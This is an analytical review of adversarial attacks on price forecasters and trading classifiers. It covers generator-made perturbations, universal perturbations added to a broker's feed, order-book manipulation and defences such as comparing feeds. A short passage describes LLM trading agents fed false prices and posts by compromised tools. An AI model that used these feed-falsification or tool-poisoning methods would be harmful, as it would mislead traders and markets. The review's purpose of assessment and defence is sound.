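The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any number into the range from −1 to 1, so multiplying its output by the budget ε keeps any entry from changing by more than ε. If ε is 0.5 and G outputs 0.2, 1 and −3 for three successive entries, the changes are 0.10, 0.38 and −0.50.

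The victim classifier sorts series into two classes. For each training series, the software adds the generator's perturbation δ, runs the classifier on the result and measures how far the output is from the wrong class. The gradient of this loss passes back through the classifier to the generator, and training adjusts only the generator's weights.

During the attack, Baronov and colleagues replace tanh with the sign function, so every entry moves by the full ε. The three changes above become 0.5, 0.5 and −0.5. This uses the whole budget, but it also makes a full-sized change to an entry the generator had barely changed. Training needs tanh because the sign function's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so the generator would get no useful gradient.

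An iterative variant runs the generator several times. Each pass takes the series as altered so far and uses a fraction of the perturbation budget, so later passes can adjust for earlier changes. To save memory, training computes gradients through only the last few passes.

A distilled variant trains the generator without running the victim. The attacker first runs a ten-step gradient attack, the "teacher", on every training series and stores the perturbations. The generator, or "student", then learns to reproduce them by minimising the squared difference. A ten-step attack may move an entry up in seven steps and down in three, for a total change of 0.4ε. The sign function could not reproduce such intermediate values, so the student keeps tanh when attacking.

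### Strength and speed against gradient attacks

Baronov and colleagues tested classification, not forecasting, and none of their three public datasets contains prices. PowerCons records a day's household electricity use in the warm or cold season. GunPoint tracks the hands of people who draw a gun or point a finger. Strawberry consists of light spectra of fruit purées, so its entries are not successive moments in time.

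The table gives the fooling rate, the percentage of test series for which the attack changed the predicted class. The attacked models are a recurrent network (LSTM), a transformer (PatchTST) and a convolutional network (ResCNN).

| Dataset and victim | One gradient step | Ten gradient steps | One-pass generator | Iterative generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons, LSTM | 36.1 | 11.3 | 18.5 | 67.4 |
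| PowerCons, PatchTST | 38.2 | 67.4 | 66.1 | 57.2 |
| PowerCons, ResCNN | 38.2 | 88.7 | 45.6 | 74.4 |
| GunPoint, LSTM | 53.3 | 82.0 | 71.3 | 77.3 |
| GunPoint, PatchTST | 87.6 | 96.9 | 77.3 | 90.7 |
| GunPoint, ResCNN | 6.4 | 98.9 | 87.3 | 77.3 |
| Strawberry, LSTM | 82.4 | 87.3 | 78.9 | 75.7 |
| Strawberry, PatchTST | 62.9 | 89.3 | 95.1 | 90.0 |
| Strawberry, ResCNN | 22.7 | 96.9 | 97.3 | 53.0 |
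| Average | 47.5 | 79.9 | 70.8 | 73.7 |

The ten-step gradient attack was the strongest in six of the nine cases. The generators came close on average, but their columns report only the best of several designs, an advantage the gradient attacks did not have. Running the generator repeatedly helped in only four cases, and against ResCNN on Strawberry it nearly halved the fooling rate.

In the first row, ten gradient steps oddly fooled the recurrent network less often than one step did, although both had the same budget, and the iterative generator fooled it six times as often. The ten-step attack therefore missed much stronger perturbations within the budget. A better-run gradient attack would probably have fooled the network about as often as the generator did.

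The distilled students did best where they had the most training series. On Strawberry, with 613, the best students nearly matched their teacher, while on GunPoint, with 50, the weaker designs fell far behind. One design fooled two Strawberry classifiers more often than its teacher. This can happen because a student is trained to copy perturbations rather than to fool the classifier, and its copying errors sometimes make the attack more effective.

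Baronov and colleagues report that both of their main generators were faster than the gradient attacks. Counting passes through the networks gives a rough estimate of the saving. A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass, so ten gradient steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, take about as much computation as 30 forward passes. The one-pass generator needs a single forward pass through a network of similar design, and the iterative one needs a forward pass for each step.

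Training also requires a forward and a backward pass through both networks for each example, which is about as much work as six forward passes. With the 180 training series of PowerCons and the maximum of 200 rounds, training takes as much work as about 216,000 forward passes. By this estimate, the generator would save that much work after about 7,400 attacks, or three weeks against a forecaster that covers 500 stocks once a day. An attacker has hours between closing prices in that case and gains little from speed, which matters more against models that trade within fractions of a second.

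The budget was 0.3 to 0.4 on normalised data. If each series was normalised to a standard deviation of one, as is usual, every entry moved by 30% to 40% of a standard deviation. For a stock whose daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, prices in a 100-day window typically spread about 4% around their mean, so the same budget applied to prices would be 1.2% to 1.6% of the price. Applied to log returns, it would be 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points a day. Luszczynski's generator drifted by 0.16 points a day, which is within the limit on returns, so a limit of this kind would have prevented the drift only if it applied to prices.

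Baronov and colleagues also try to prove that a good generator does almost as well as the best possible perturbation. They conclude that if the generator's perturbation is a distance η from the best one, the loss falls short by at most a multiple of η². The proof wrongly drops a term proportional to η. The best perturbation usually lies at the edge of the budget, where the loss is still rising, so the shortfall is proportional to η rather than η². For the linear forecaster with 100 returns, a generator that used 90% of the budget on every return would raise the forecast by 0.9% instead of 1%. The paper's bound would give a shortfall of zero, because it depends on the curvature of the loss, which is zero for a linear model.

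### What the attacker has to know

Baronov and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, which is true only after training. They acknowledge later in the paper that standard training sends gradients through the victim at every step. The distilled variant also needs gradients, but only once, to produce the teacher's perturbations. They suggest that a query-based attack could produce these perturbations instead, but every teacher in their experiments used gradients.

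The reported experiments do not establish that the attacks transfer between classifiers. A generator still worked when its architecture differed from the victim's, for example when a transformer generated perturbations against a recurrent network, but that generator had trained on the recurrent network's gradients. Testing transfer would require training a generator against one classifier and using it on another.

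The method therefore suits an attacker who copies the model once and later has access only to the data. An intruder might steal a forecaster's weights, train a generator elsewhere and then alter the feed. If the firm retrains its forecaster in the meantime, the attack depends on whether it transfers to the new version, and Baronov and colleagues did not test this.

The training target would also need to change for prices. The generator learns to push the classifier towards the opposite of the true class. This works with GunPoint because the true class can be identified from the series, but a price history gives very little indication of whether the stock will rise tomorrow. If a rise and a fall are equally likely, the generator minimises its average loss by pushing the classifier's output towards 50%, which makes the forecast uncertain instead of wrong. To make a trading model buy, the attacker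 would have to train the generator on a fixed target such as "up", as Luszczynski did with the slope of N-HiTS forecasts.

### One closing price in 100 windows

If a forecaster takes 100 days of input, each closing price appears in 100 successive windows, and a generator run separately on each window could give that day conflicting values. For example, suppose a forecaster multiplies the last three closing prices, oldest first, by −0.5, 0.3 and 1.2 and adds the results, and an attacker can change each price by at most $0.50. The attacker raises the forecast most by lowering the oldest price by $0.50 and raising the other two by $0.50, which adds (0.5 + 0.3 + 1.2) × $0.50 = $1.00. The table shows the false prices for three successive forecasts, with the true prices in the top row.

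| Forecast made on | Monday, 100 | Tuesday, 101 | Wednesday, 102 | Thursday, 101 | Friday, 103 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday | 99.50 | 101.50 | 102.50 | | |
| Thursday | | 100.50 | 102.50 | 101.50 | |
| Friday | | | 101.50 | 101.50 | 103.50 |

Wednesday's closing price is 102.50 in the first two windows and 101.50 in the third. Malware that rewrites each window just before the model reads it could insert both values, although saved windows would reveal the conflict. An attacker who falsifies the data feed can't insert both, because the feed delivers each closing price once and the victim stores it.

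When each day has only one price, the attacker has to weigh that price's effects on several forecasts. Raising Wednesday's price by $1 adds $1.20 to Wednesday's forecast and $0.30 to Thursday's but takes $0.50 off Friday's, a net increase of $1.00. The same holds for every day in a long series, so the best way to raise the forecasts together is to raise every price by $0.50. Each forecast then rises by $0.50, half as much as before. Today's price in the feed also rises by $0.50, so the predicted gain does not change, and a rule that compares the forecast with that price would buy nothing extra.

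An attacker targeting only Friday's forecast can still raise it by the full $1.00 by sending 101.50, 101.50 and 103.50. But the attacker must send the low price on Wednesday, which lowers that day's forecast by $0.60. Consistency therefore weakens a sustained attack more than one planned for a single forecast. The attacker can plan easily here because the weights never change. In a deep forecaster, the gradient also depends on later prices, which the attacker would have to guess.

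### One value per time step

Su and colleagues call a perturbation "temporally unified" if it has a single value per time step. To compute one, they take every window that contains a given time step, add up the loss gradients for that step and use the sign of the sum to update the shared value. They repeat this ten times, carrying over part of each update's direction to the next. In the three-day example, this would produce the uniform increase of $0.50.

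The tests covered four forecasters on data from electricity transformers, electricity consumption and road traffic. Each model took 96 time steps as input and forecast the next 96, and the generated changes were limited to 10% of each reading. Averaged over the four models, the mean squared error rose by 10.9% on the transformer data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on traffic. These increases are modest for such a large limit, which would allow a $10 change to the price of a $100 share.

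Another experiment used the usual attacks, without requiring consistency, on traffic data and one of the forecasters, TimesNet. The table gives the increase in mean squared error.

| Attack on TimesNet | Separate values in each window | One value per time step |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 85.9% | 3.8% |
| Projected gradient descent | 59.6% | 2.8% |
| Pushing each forecast up or down | 105.3% | 1.2% |
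| Temporally unified | not applicable | 15.5% |

Published attack strengths measured on separate windows can overstate the risk from a falsified feed several times over. The strongest attack in the table lost nearly all its effect, and even the method designed for consistency achieved only about a seventh of that attack's original increase.

The temporally unified method outperforms the other attacks partly because of how Su and colleagues adapted those attacks. For each time step, they picked one of the conflicting values at random. In the three-day example, random picks would raise each forecast by about $0.17 on average, compared with $0.50 for summing the gradients. An attack that averaged the conflicting values would be a fairer comparison.

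The method would also not work unchanged on live prices, because it chooses the value for each time step using later windows that contain that step and the true outcomes of the forecasts made from those windows. With 96 steps of input and 96 of forecast, it uses data from up to 191 steps later, which is about nine months of trading for daily closing prices. The results measure what one value per time step could do with hindsight, so a live attacker would probably do worse.

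Attacks transferred weakly between models. On traffic data, the single gradient step that raised TimesNet's error by 86% raised the average error of three other forecasters by only 0.2%, and one of them became slightly more accurate. Temporally unified perturbations transferred better, raising average error by 6.5%, 8.0% and 2.1% on the three datasets. Su and colleagues say that adding up gradients from many windows finds patterns that different models share, and their plots show similar perturbations from all four models. Even so, an attacker without the victim's model would have achieved little on the traffic data, so the result is more reassuring for firms that keep their models secret than Zeng and colleagues' warning about transfer suggests.

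### Attacking only selected steps

An attacker can also leave most of the data unchanged. *INTARG* (Kirman Tokgoz, Gungor and colleagues, 2026) attacks a small convolutional network that forecasts electricity use one minute ahead. The attacker has the model's gradients but sees only a rolling buffer of recent data, and must decide each minute whether to attack.

Whether the software attacks a time step depends on the width of a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the next value with a set probability. The software keeps a history of recent widths and applies an ordinary gradient attack when the current one is among the widest, for instance in the top 10%. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues report up to 2.42 times the error while attacking fewer than 10% of time steps.

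That figure is the error at the selected steps divided by the error under an attack that ignored the intervals. It does not compare the attacked forecast with a clean one, and the two sets of steps are not equally hard to forecast. A wide interval means that the model is uncertain, although Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues call it a sign of high confidence. They themselves write that the intervals widen in volatile periods, so the method selects minutes when the forecast would probably have been poor even without an attack.

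The published errors support this interpretation. The comparison that produced the 2.42 figure used data from 25 homes in Austin, Texas. The readings ranged from 0 to 1, and the attacker could change them by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.15.

| Budget | Error at selected steps | Error without selection | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.241 | 0.100 | 2.4 |
| 0.10 | 0.268 | 0.140 | 1.9 |
| 0.15 | 0.289 | 0.177 | 1.6 |

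Extending a straight line through the errors at the first two budgets back to a budget of zero gives an error of about 0.21 at the selected steps and 0.06 without selection. Two other gradient attacks on the same homes give almost the same zero-budget errors. If these rough estimates are right, the smallest attack added about 0.03 at the selected steps and 0.04 without selection. Most of the 2.42 would then come from choosing difficult minutes rather than from doing more damage in them.

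Selection also seemed to make the attack harder to detect. On data from a separate household, with the smallest budget and one gradient step, a detector's F1 score fell from 0.369 to 0.165. The F1 score combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to false alarms. The detector still caught many attacks, but it also flagged many clean inputs. A detector may flag volatile minutes as unusual even when they are unaltered.

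The experiment counts the error only at the attacked steps. In a live feed, a false reading would stay in the input window and affect later forecasts too. For a trading model, the distance between the forecast and the threshold for an order is a better guide to the risk at a given moment. Under the earlier rule of buying above 0.5%, an attack has to raise a forecast of 0.39% by only 0.11 percentage points to reach the threshold, however wide the forecast's interval is.

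### Whether newer forecasters resist

Users can apply pretrained forecasters to new data without further training. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested six of them on eight datasets. They used the query attack described earlier on all six and gradient attacks on the four that allow them.

The first two columns below show the average increase in error across the datasets, as a multiple of the clean error, so 1 means that the error doubled. The last two cover targeted attacks that aimed to add a steady drift to the forecast, which is close to Luszczynski's goal of a steeper slope. They show the share of the distance to the target forecast that the attack closed.

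| Model | Error increase, gradients | Error increase, queries | Drift achieved, gradients | Drift achieved, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.2 | 80% | 59% |
| TabPFN-TS | not tested | 1.4 | not tested | 49% |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 | 12% | 46% |
| Chronos | not tested | 0.43 | not tested | 6% |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 | 64% | 25% |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 | 9% | 4% |

Pretraining evidently does not guarantee resistance to attack. TimesFM was among the most accurate models on clean data and by far the easiest to attack. UniTS was the most resistant overall. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its training on several kinds of task, but the six models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the cause.

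Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked Chronos only with queries, because it converts values into discrete tokens, which blocks ordinary gradient attacks. Against TimesFM, gradient attacks caused about 15 times as much damage as query attacks. Chronos may therefore be less safe than it looks, since little damage from query attacks alone is weak evidence of resistance.

The sizes of these perturbations are hard to interpret because the limits scale with the input's variance, which has squared units. Without rescaling, a price history in cents would get a limit 100 times larger, relative to the price, than the same history in dollars. The limits and data were the same for all the models, so their ranking is more informative than the multiples.

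Longer inputs made the attacks stronger. When the attacker could alter half of the input, extending it from 128 to 512 steps increased the error under attack more than sevenfold. In tests by Su and colleagues, by contrast, errors under attack fell as the input grew from 48 to 120 steps. The consistency requirement may explain part of the difference, because in a longer window each false value has to work for more forecasts. Better clean forecasts may also have contributed, since longer inputs tend to improve them and Su and colleagues plotted the total error for this test rather than the increase caused by the attack.

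Larger models were usually more vulnerable to gradient attacks, though the 500-million-parameter version of TimesFM was less vulnerable than the 200-million-parameter version. Model size had no consistent effect on vulnerability to query-based attacks.

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Fault*, tested 21 forecasters on energy and weather data with simulated faults, such as failing sensors, rather than deliberate attacks. Errors grew most for TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai, averaging 366 to 555 times the clean error. Almost all of that increase came from two severe kinds of fault. One combines a lasting change in the series with missing data, and the other spreads from sensor to sensor. A naive forecast that repeats the last value also became 106 times worse, so the faults must have changed recent readings enormously. Under the two milder kinds, the three pretrained models typically lost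 no more than 8% in accuracy, about the same as many ordinary models. The results provide little evidence about small perturbations.

Newer versions have replaced several of the models that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues attacked. *Evaluating the Generalizability of Foundation Models for Extreme Environmental Events* (2026) describes second-generation releases of Chronos and Moirai with different architectures. *Decouple to Reuse* (2026) lists TimesFM 2.5, which accepts much longer inputs, and Chronos-Bolt, which outputs its whole forecast at once instead of token by token. If Chronos-Bolt also no longer converts values into tokens, it lacks the obstacle that prevented gradient attacks on the original. The results for the older versions don't establish how any of these newer models would perform under attack.

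Firms may also fine-tune a pretrained model on their own data, which can introduce new weaknesses. *SIFT* (2026) reports that slight input changes can cause disproportionate changes in the forecasts of fine-tuned models, and proposes including adversarial examples in fine-tuning.

*Kronos* (2025) presents a model that, unlike the other six, was built for markets. On exchanges including Shanghai and Nasdaq, its price forecasts had a correlation of between 0.03 and 0.07 with actual outcomes, higher than that of most competing models. When correlations are this low, forecast error is a poor measure of an attack on prices, because almost all of the error is present without the attack. For well-calibrated forecasts with a correlation of 0.06, reversing the direction of every forecast would raise the mean squared error by only about 1.4%.

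## A fixed perturbation added to a broker's price feed

An attacker who falsifies live prices can't compute the best perturbation for an input window until the window's last price arrives, and by then the model may already have made its forecast. In *When Bots Take Over the Stock Market*, Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem by computing one perturbation from past prices and adding it to later ones. Their 2021 revision also tests several defences.

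### Three ways to falsify the feed

The victim is a trading program that receives one-minute prices from an online broker. An outsider could intercept the data on its way to one customer, a malicious broker could send false prices, or an intruder could make an honest broker's systems send them. The last two attacks can reach every customer.

Interception was a realistic threat at the time. *Are You Trading Stocks Securely* (Hernandez, 2018) found that nine desktop trading applications and two mobile ones sent some data unencrypted. Someone who controlled part of the network, such as a public Wi-Fi router, could in some cases have changed the bid and ask prices a user saw. Those tests are eight years old, so they give little indication of how many applications have the problem today. Encrypting and authenticating the connection stops an interceptor from changing prices, but doesn't protect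 against false prices that come from the broker.

Nehemya and colleagues assume that whoever controls the model's prediction also controls the trading program. They measured predictions, not trades or losses.

### What the three classifiers predicted

The data were minute-by-minute prices of companies in the S&P 500, with about four months of training data ending on 1 January 2018. Each input covers 25 minutes. The software divides these into five-minute blocks and computes three features for each block: the log return from the previous block's average price to the current block's, the standard deviation of the prices, and their trend (the slope of the line of best fit). Two more features come from the time of day, for a total of 17.

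An ordinary feed-forward network, a convolutional network and a recurrent network each used these features to predict whether the price would rise or fall over the next five minutes. They were right on about 65% to 68% of test inputs, and Nehemya and colleagues consider anything above 50% enough to build a profitable strategy.

A correct prediction of "up" doesn't guarantee a profit. *Taking Over the Stock Market*, the notebook of code and results for the 2021 version, counts "up" as correct when the average price over the next five minutes exceeds the average over the last five. Suppose the last five closing prices are 100.00, 100.02, 100.04, 100.06 and 100.08, which average 100.04. If the price then stays at 100.08, the next average is higher and "up" is correct, but someone who bought at 100.08 has gained nothing.

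This effect alone could explain the networks' accuracy. Suppose that price changes from minute to minute are normally distributed and completely unpredictable. The trend over the last five minutes still has a correlation of 0.53 with the change from one five-minute average to the next. A rule that answers "up" whenever the trend is upward would therefore be right this often:

½ + arcsin(0.53)/π ≈ 68%

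The networks did no better than this rule would on random prices, so their accuracy is not evidence that they could predict profitable price movements.

### One perturbation for many windows

To compute the perturbation, the attacker collects 120 past windows from three trading days, with rises and falls about equally represented. The attacker then looks for a single list of 25 changes, δ, that makes the classifier f answer "up" on most of them:

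f(x + δ) = "up" for at least a chosen share of the windows x, subject to √(Σδᵢ²) ≤ ε

Here ε limits the combined size of the 25 changes rather than the size of each one. The algorithm starts with δ at zero and works through the windows in small batches. If the classifier predicts "up" for too few windows in a batch, the algorithm uses the classifier's gradients to find a small change that pushes the predictions toward "up". It adds this change to δ and scales δ down if it exceeds the limit. It stops once the classifier predicts "up" for the required share of windows.

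The mixture of rises and falls is necessary because the attacker won't know which is coming when the perturbation is used. The perturbation has to turn "down" into "up" and leave an existing "up" unchanged. Researchers first developed such universal perturbations for images. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading* (2020) builds them from orders instead of false prices.

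This is an optimisation and does not use a generator, which could supply many different perturbations. For image classifiers, *NAG* (2017) reports that repeated optimisations end at nearly the same universal perturbation, even with different starting points or a different order of training data. Hayes and Danezis (2017), in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models*, trained a network to output universal perturbations, and it fooled image classifiers more effectively than earlier methods. Such a network starts from random numbers, so it can produce a new perturbation each time. An attacker could then change the perturbation daily, and a defender who had identified one would not recognise the next. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), a survey, notes that this variety is also useful for adversarial training.

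Variety among perturbations may matter less for these price classifiers. If the classifiers mostly follow the trend of the last few minutes, every effective perturbation has to steepen that trend, so a generator would produce few that differ much from each other.

### Results at about 0.02% of the price

The main white-box test covered Google, Amazon, BlackRock, IBM and Apple over six weeks, from 5 January to 15 February 2018. For each stock and week, Nehemya and colleagues drew 100 windows that preceded a rise and 100 that preceded a fall. They changed only the closing prices, by an average of 0.02% to 0.03%. The table gives the percentage of windows that each network classified as "up".

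| Network | True prices | Random noise of the same average size | Fixed perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward | 51.87 | 53.36 | 93.12 |
| Convolutional | 51.73 | 53.35 | 92.35 |
| Recurrent | 50.72 | 52.40 | 93.27 |

Because half the windows preceded a rise, the networks already predicted "up" about half the time without the attack. The attack therefore raised that share by 41 to 43 percentage points, while random noise raised it by less than two. Accuracy under attack must have fallen to near 50%, since a classifier that almost always predicts "up" gets most rises right and most falls wrong.

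The table understates the effect of noise, because many of the changes it caused cancelled out. Noise altered 15% to 17% of predictions, some from "down" to "up" and others the reverse. The fixed perturbation altered 41% to 43%, almost all from "down" to "up". Nehemya and colleagues define these percentages as the share of predictions that were wrong, but the notebook counts predictions that differ from the original ones. Only the notebook's definition fits the figures, because the networks were wrong about a third of the time even on true prices.

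The attack worked about equally well at different share prices. It produced "up" on 91% of windows for five stocks above $900, 90% for five between $400 and $650, and 94% for five between $100 and $200. The tests included no cheaper shares, for which rounding would matter because US shares were quoted in whole cents and 0.02% of a $20 share is 0.4 cents.

A change of 0.02% is a hundredth of Luszczynski's budget, but prices also move much less in a minute than in a day. If a stock's daily returns have a standard deviation of 1%, the standard deviation of its one-minute returns over a 390-minute trading day is about 1%/√390 = 0.05%. Changes in individual minutes can also be larger than the average. The notebook allows up to 0.075% in any one minute, and the typical average of 0.024% would result from changing nine closing prices by 0.067% each and leaving the other 16 alone.

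Changes of that size are enough to fool the trend rule. For five closing prices p₁ to p₅, the trend is:

m = (−2p₁ − p₂ + p₄ + 2p₅) / 10

Lowering the first two prices by 0.067% and raising the last two by the same amount increases the trend by 0.6 × 0.067% = 0.04% of the price per minute. On random prices with the volatility above, the trend has a standard deviation of about 0.026%. The trend would therefore be upward about 94% of the time with the attack, compared with 50% without it.

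The one-line rule is about as accurate as the three neural networks and about as easy to fool. This suggests that the weakness comes mostly from the prediction task, in which a few cents can decide the answer, though it doesn't prove that the networks learned the same rule. A more sophisticated network trained on the same task would probably have a similar weakness.

### Six weeks of use

The attack became less effective over the six weeks. The table gives the results for the feed-forward network, in percent.

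| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified "up" under attack | 99.3 | 97.9 | 97.3 | 96.1 | 79.7 | 88.4 |
| Predictions changed by random noise | 22.1 | 23.0 | 15.1 | 13.8 | 6.6 | 6.8 |

Nehemya and colleagues attribute the gradual decline to the increasing time since the days on which they computed the perturbation. The stock market fell sharply several times in the fifth week, 2 to 8 February, and they suggest that a perturbation computed in a normal market is less effective at making a model predict a rise when the whole market is falling.

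Much of the decline probably came from rising volatility rather than from the perturbation becoming outdated. As prices moved more, a change of 0.02% mattered less relative to their ordinary movements. The second row supports this explanation, because random noise cannot become outdated, yet it also changed fewer and fewer predictions. For the trend rule, tripling the volatility would reduce the attack's success from 99.3% to about 79%, close to the actual figure for the fifth week. The experiment therefore doesn't establish how quickly a universal perturbation goes out of date. In calm markets, one might remain effective for much longer than six weeks.

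### Transfer between similar models

For the black-box test, Nehemya and colleagues computed a perturbation on one network and used it against the other two. On IBM and Apple shares, those two predicted "up" on 93% to 95% of windows, about the same as the network it was computed on. They think the perturbation transferred this well because the data was prepared in a similar way for all three models.

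The models also learned from the same stock's prices and predicted the same thing, so the only thing the attacker didn't know was the neural network's design. That may be the least important part if all three networks follow the recent trend. A real firm might use other features, a different forecast period or data from many stocks, which the experiment doesn't cover. Perturbations transferred far less well between the forecasters that Su and colleagues tested.

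High transfer is more plausible among traders who use the same software. Nehemya and colleagues note that few open-source trading programs exist, so inexperienced traders may use similar models. A broker that falsified its feed could then mislead many of them at once. They warn that this could set off a chain reaction in the market, but they did not simulate one.

### One perturbation in a moving window

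A fixed perturbation doesn't require knowing future prices, but it still assigns conflicting values to the same price in overlapping windows. If the program makes a forecast every minute, the closing price for 10:25 comes last in one window and second to last in the next. The tests altered each window separately, which a broker could not do.

The trend rule shows how much this could matter. Over five successive one-minute forecasts, the same closing price has weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2. These sum to zero, so any false price that raises some forecasts lowers others by the same total. An attacker who wants an "up" forecast every minute gains almost nothing on average. If the program makes a forecast every five minutes, each price affects only one forecast, and the attacker can repeat the same changes in every block. The success rates above would then apply to a falsified feed, if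 the attacker knew when the program makes its forecasts.

### Detectors trained on the known perturbation

Nehemya and colleagues trained a small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier to detect altered windows of Apple prices. The nearest-neighbour classifier finds the five most similar training windows and takes a majority vote. They trained both detectors on examples of the exact perturbations used in the test, an advantage that a real defender would rarely have.

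Even so, the neural detector's results are unimpressive. In the notebook, it correctly classifies 94.1% of its training windows, but 90% of those windows were genuine, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have scored 90%. The neural detector caught 41% of the attacks if all its errors were missed attacks, and more if some were false alarms.

The nearest-neighbour detector had a different problem. The notebook doesn't put the features on a common scale, so a one-minute difference in time of day outweighs typical differences in returns and trends. The detector therefore compares each window mainly with about 50 others from the same minute of the day. Rescaling the features would give a fairer test of the method. Instead of training a detector, a defender who already knows a fixed perturbation could subtract it from the feed and check whether the prediction changes.

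### The accuracy cost of retraining

The second defence was adversarial training, again on Apple prices. Nehemya and colleagues replaced part of the feed-forward network's training data with altered windows that kept their correct labels, then retrained the network and attacked it again. The attack success below averages the results for one perturbation meant to produce "up" predictions and one meant to produce "down" predictions, so a network unaffected by both would score 50%.

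| Altered share of training data | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success | 94.4 | 94.0 | 88.2 | 76.2 | 71.3 |
| Reported accuracy | 69.8 | 65.7 | 67.6 | 61.7 | 55.0 |

When altered windows made up 40% of the training data, the attack was still about half as effective as before, measured from the 50% baseline. Accuracy fell by almost 15 points, which looks like a very poor tradeoff for a trading firm.

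The loss of accuracy on unaltered prices is probably smaller than reported. Nehemya and colleagues present the second row as accuracy on unaltered data, but the notebook's code measures it on a held-out part of the mixed data, which also contains altered windows. If a network kept its accuracy of 69.8% on unaltered windows but managed only 50% on altered ones, its overall score with 40% altered windows would be 0.6 × 69.8 + 0.4 × 50 = 61.9%. More than half of the reported fall could therefore occur without any loss of accuracy on unaltered prices. The rest suggests some real loss, though accuracy rises between the 10% and 20% columns, so differences of a few points may be chance.

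Retraining probably protects the network less than the notebook's results suggest, because the notebook tests every retrained network with the perturbations computed for the original one. An attacker who computed new perturbations against the retrained network would probably succeed more than 71% of the time. Mądry and colleagues avoided this problem by recomputing the attack throughout training.

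### Comparing one feed with another

Nehemya and colleagues also suggest comparing data from several brokers. This is the most promising of their defences because it checks whether the prices are false rather than whether they resemble a known attack. The check applies equally to changes made with gradients, a generator or a fixed list, and it does not reduce the model's accuracy.

The changes are also large enough to notice in heavily traded shares. For a $170 share, 0.067% is 11 cents. Two unaltered feeds may show different closing prices for the same minute, for instance because their clocks differ and they record different trades as the last one. A one-second clock difference would typically change that price by about one cent at the volatility used earlier. An alarm triggered by a five-cent difference between feeds would ignore most such discrepancies and still catch the larger false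 prices. Detection is harder in markets where each broker quotes its own prices, as in much currency trading, because unaltered quotes can differ by more than the size of the attack's changes.

A trader can also check a single feed for inconsistencies. Each one-minute record normally includes the highest, lowest and closing prices. Because the attack changes only the closing price, it can push that price outside the minute's range. If prices move randomly with the volatility above, a closing price raised by 0.067% would exceed the minute's true high about four times out of five. An attacker could falsify the highs and lows too, so this check can supplement a second feed but not replace it.

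Two feeds are useful only if they are independent. In October 2026, a network fault at a Nasdaq site in New Jersey caused gaps in both the primary and secondary feeds from that site, according to KSL's *Nasdaq reports network disruption, US equities data feeds impacted*. Nasdaq told customers to switch to feeds from Chicago. An intruder at a shared site could also affect both feeds. A firm needs a plan for accidental gaps too, because a program that stops trading whenever its second feed fails would stop during every such fault.

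New European rules could make an independent reference easier to obtain. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/… supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025) sets standards for consolidated tapes, which combine price data from many trading venues into one stream. A tape's operator must run automated price and volume alerts. The operator must still publish data that are probably wrong, but flag the problem publicly. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/…* (2025) require the connections that carry data to the tape to support secure transmission and verify each party's identity.

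These rules do not cover the feed that a broker sends to its customers, and alerts designed to catch reporting errors would probably miss a change of 0.067%. The rules help mainly by protecting a record that traders can compare with their broker's prices. The comparison is reliable only if traders get the record without going through the broker, since a dishonest broker could falsify both.

Trading agents built on large language models, which can request prices and news through software tools, raise the same problem. *TradeTrap* (2025) describes an attack in which a compromised server returns false prices and false social media posts that support them, so an agent that compared the two would find that they agreed. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) considers attacks through false news and social media data, and assumes the agent does not strictly verify where its data came from or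 check sources against one another.

A firm that cannot compare feeds before every trade can store the prices behind each prediction and check them against official exchange records each night. This wouldn't prevent the first loss, but it would expose a fixed perturbation within a day, long before the experiment's six weeks were over. According to *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), studies of language-model traders generally lack a record of each decision's inputs and their sources, so nobody could run this check on them.

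## Orders that change what a model reads from the order book

Comparing feeds does not expose an attacker who places real orders. *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, by Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2021), studies this kind of attack on models that read the order book.

### One average from twenty prices

If a new buy order matches or exceeds the lowest selling price in the book, a trade takes place and the traded shares leave the book. Unmatched orders can stay there for a long time.

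Goldblum and colleagues took the ten best buying prices and the ten best selling prices and reduced each snapshot of the book to one number, the size-weighted average (SWA):

SWA = Σ(price × size) / Σ(size)

Both sums cover all twenty prices. Here is a smaller book with two levels on each side:

| Order | Price | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Second-best sell | $9.02 | 200 |
| Best sell | $9.01 | 300 |
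| Best buy | $9.00 | 300 |
| Second-best buy | $8.99 | 200 |

The orders are worth $9,005 in total and cover 1,000 shares, so the average price is $9.005. If an attacker offers another 250 shares at $9.02, the totals become $11,260 and 1,250 shares, and the average price rises to $9.008. Nobody has traded, and the best prices have not changed.

In general, adding s shares at price p to a book of S shares with average A moves the average by:

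s · (p − A) / (S + s)

Orders priced far from the average therefore move it the most. The same 250 shares at the best selling price, $9.01, would raise the average by 0.1 cents instead of 0.3. With ten levels a cent apart, an order at the tenth level would move the average 19 times as far as one of the same size at the first.

A model that reads only the size-weighted average also cannot distinguish a rise in the share price from an increase in sell orders, because both raise the average. Added sell orders usually point to a fall in price. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, note that many researchers predict the next price move from the imbalance between buy and sell volume.

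### Carrying an order through the book

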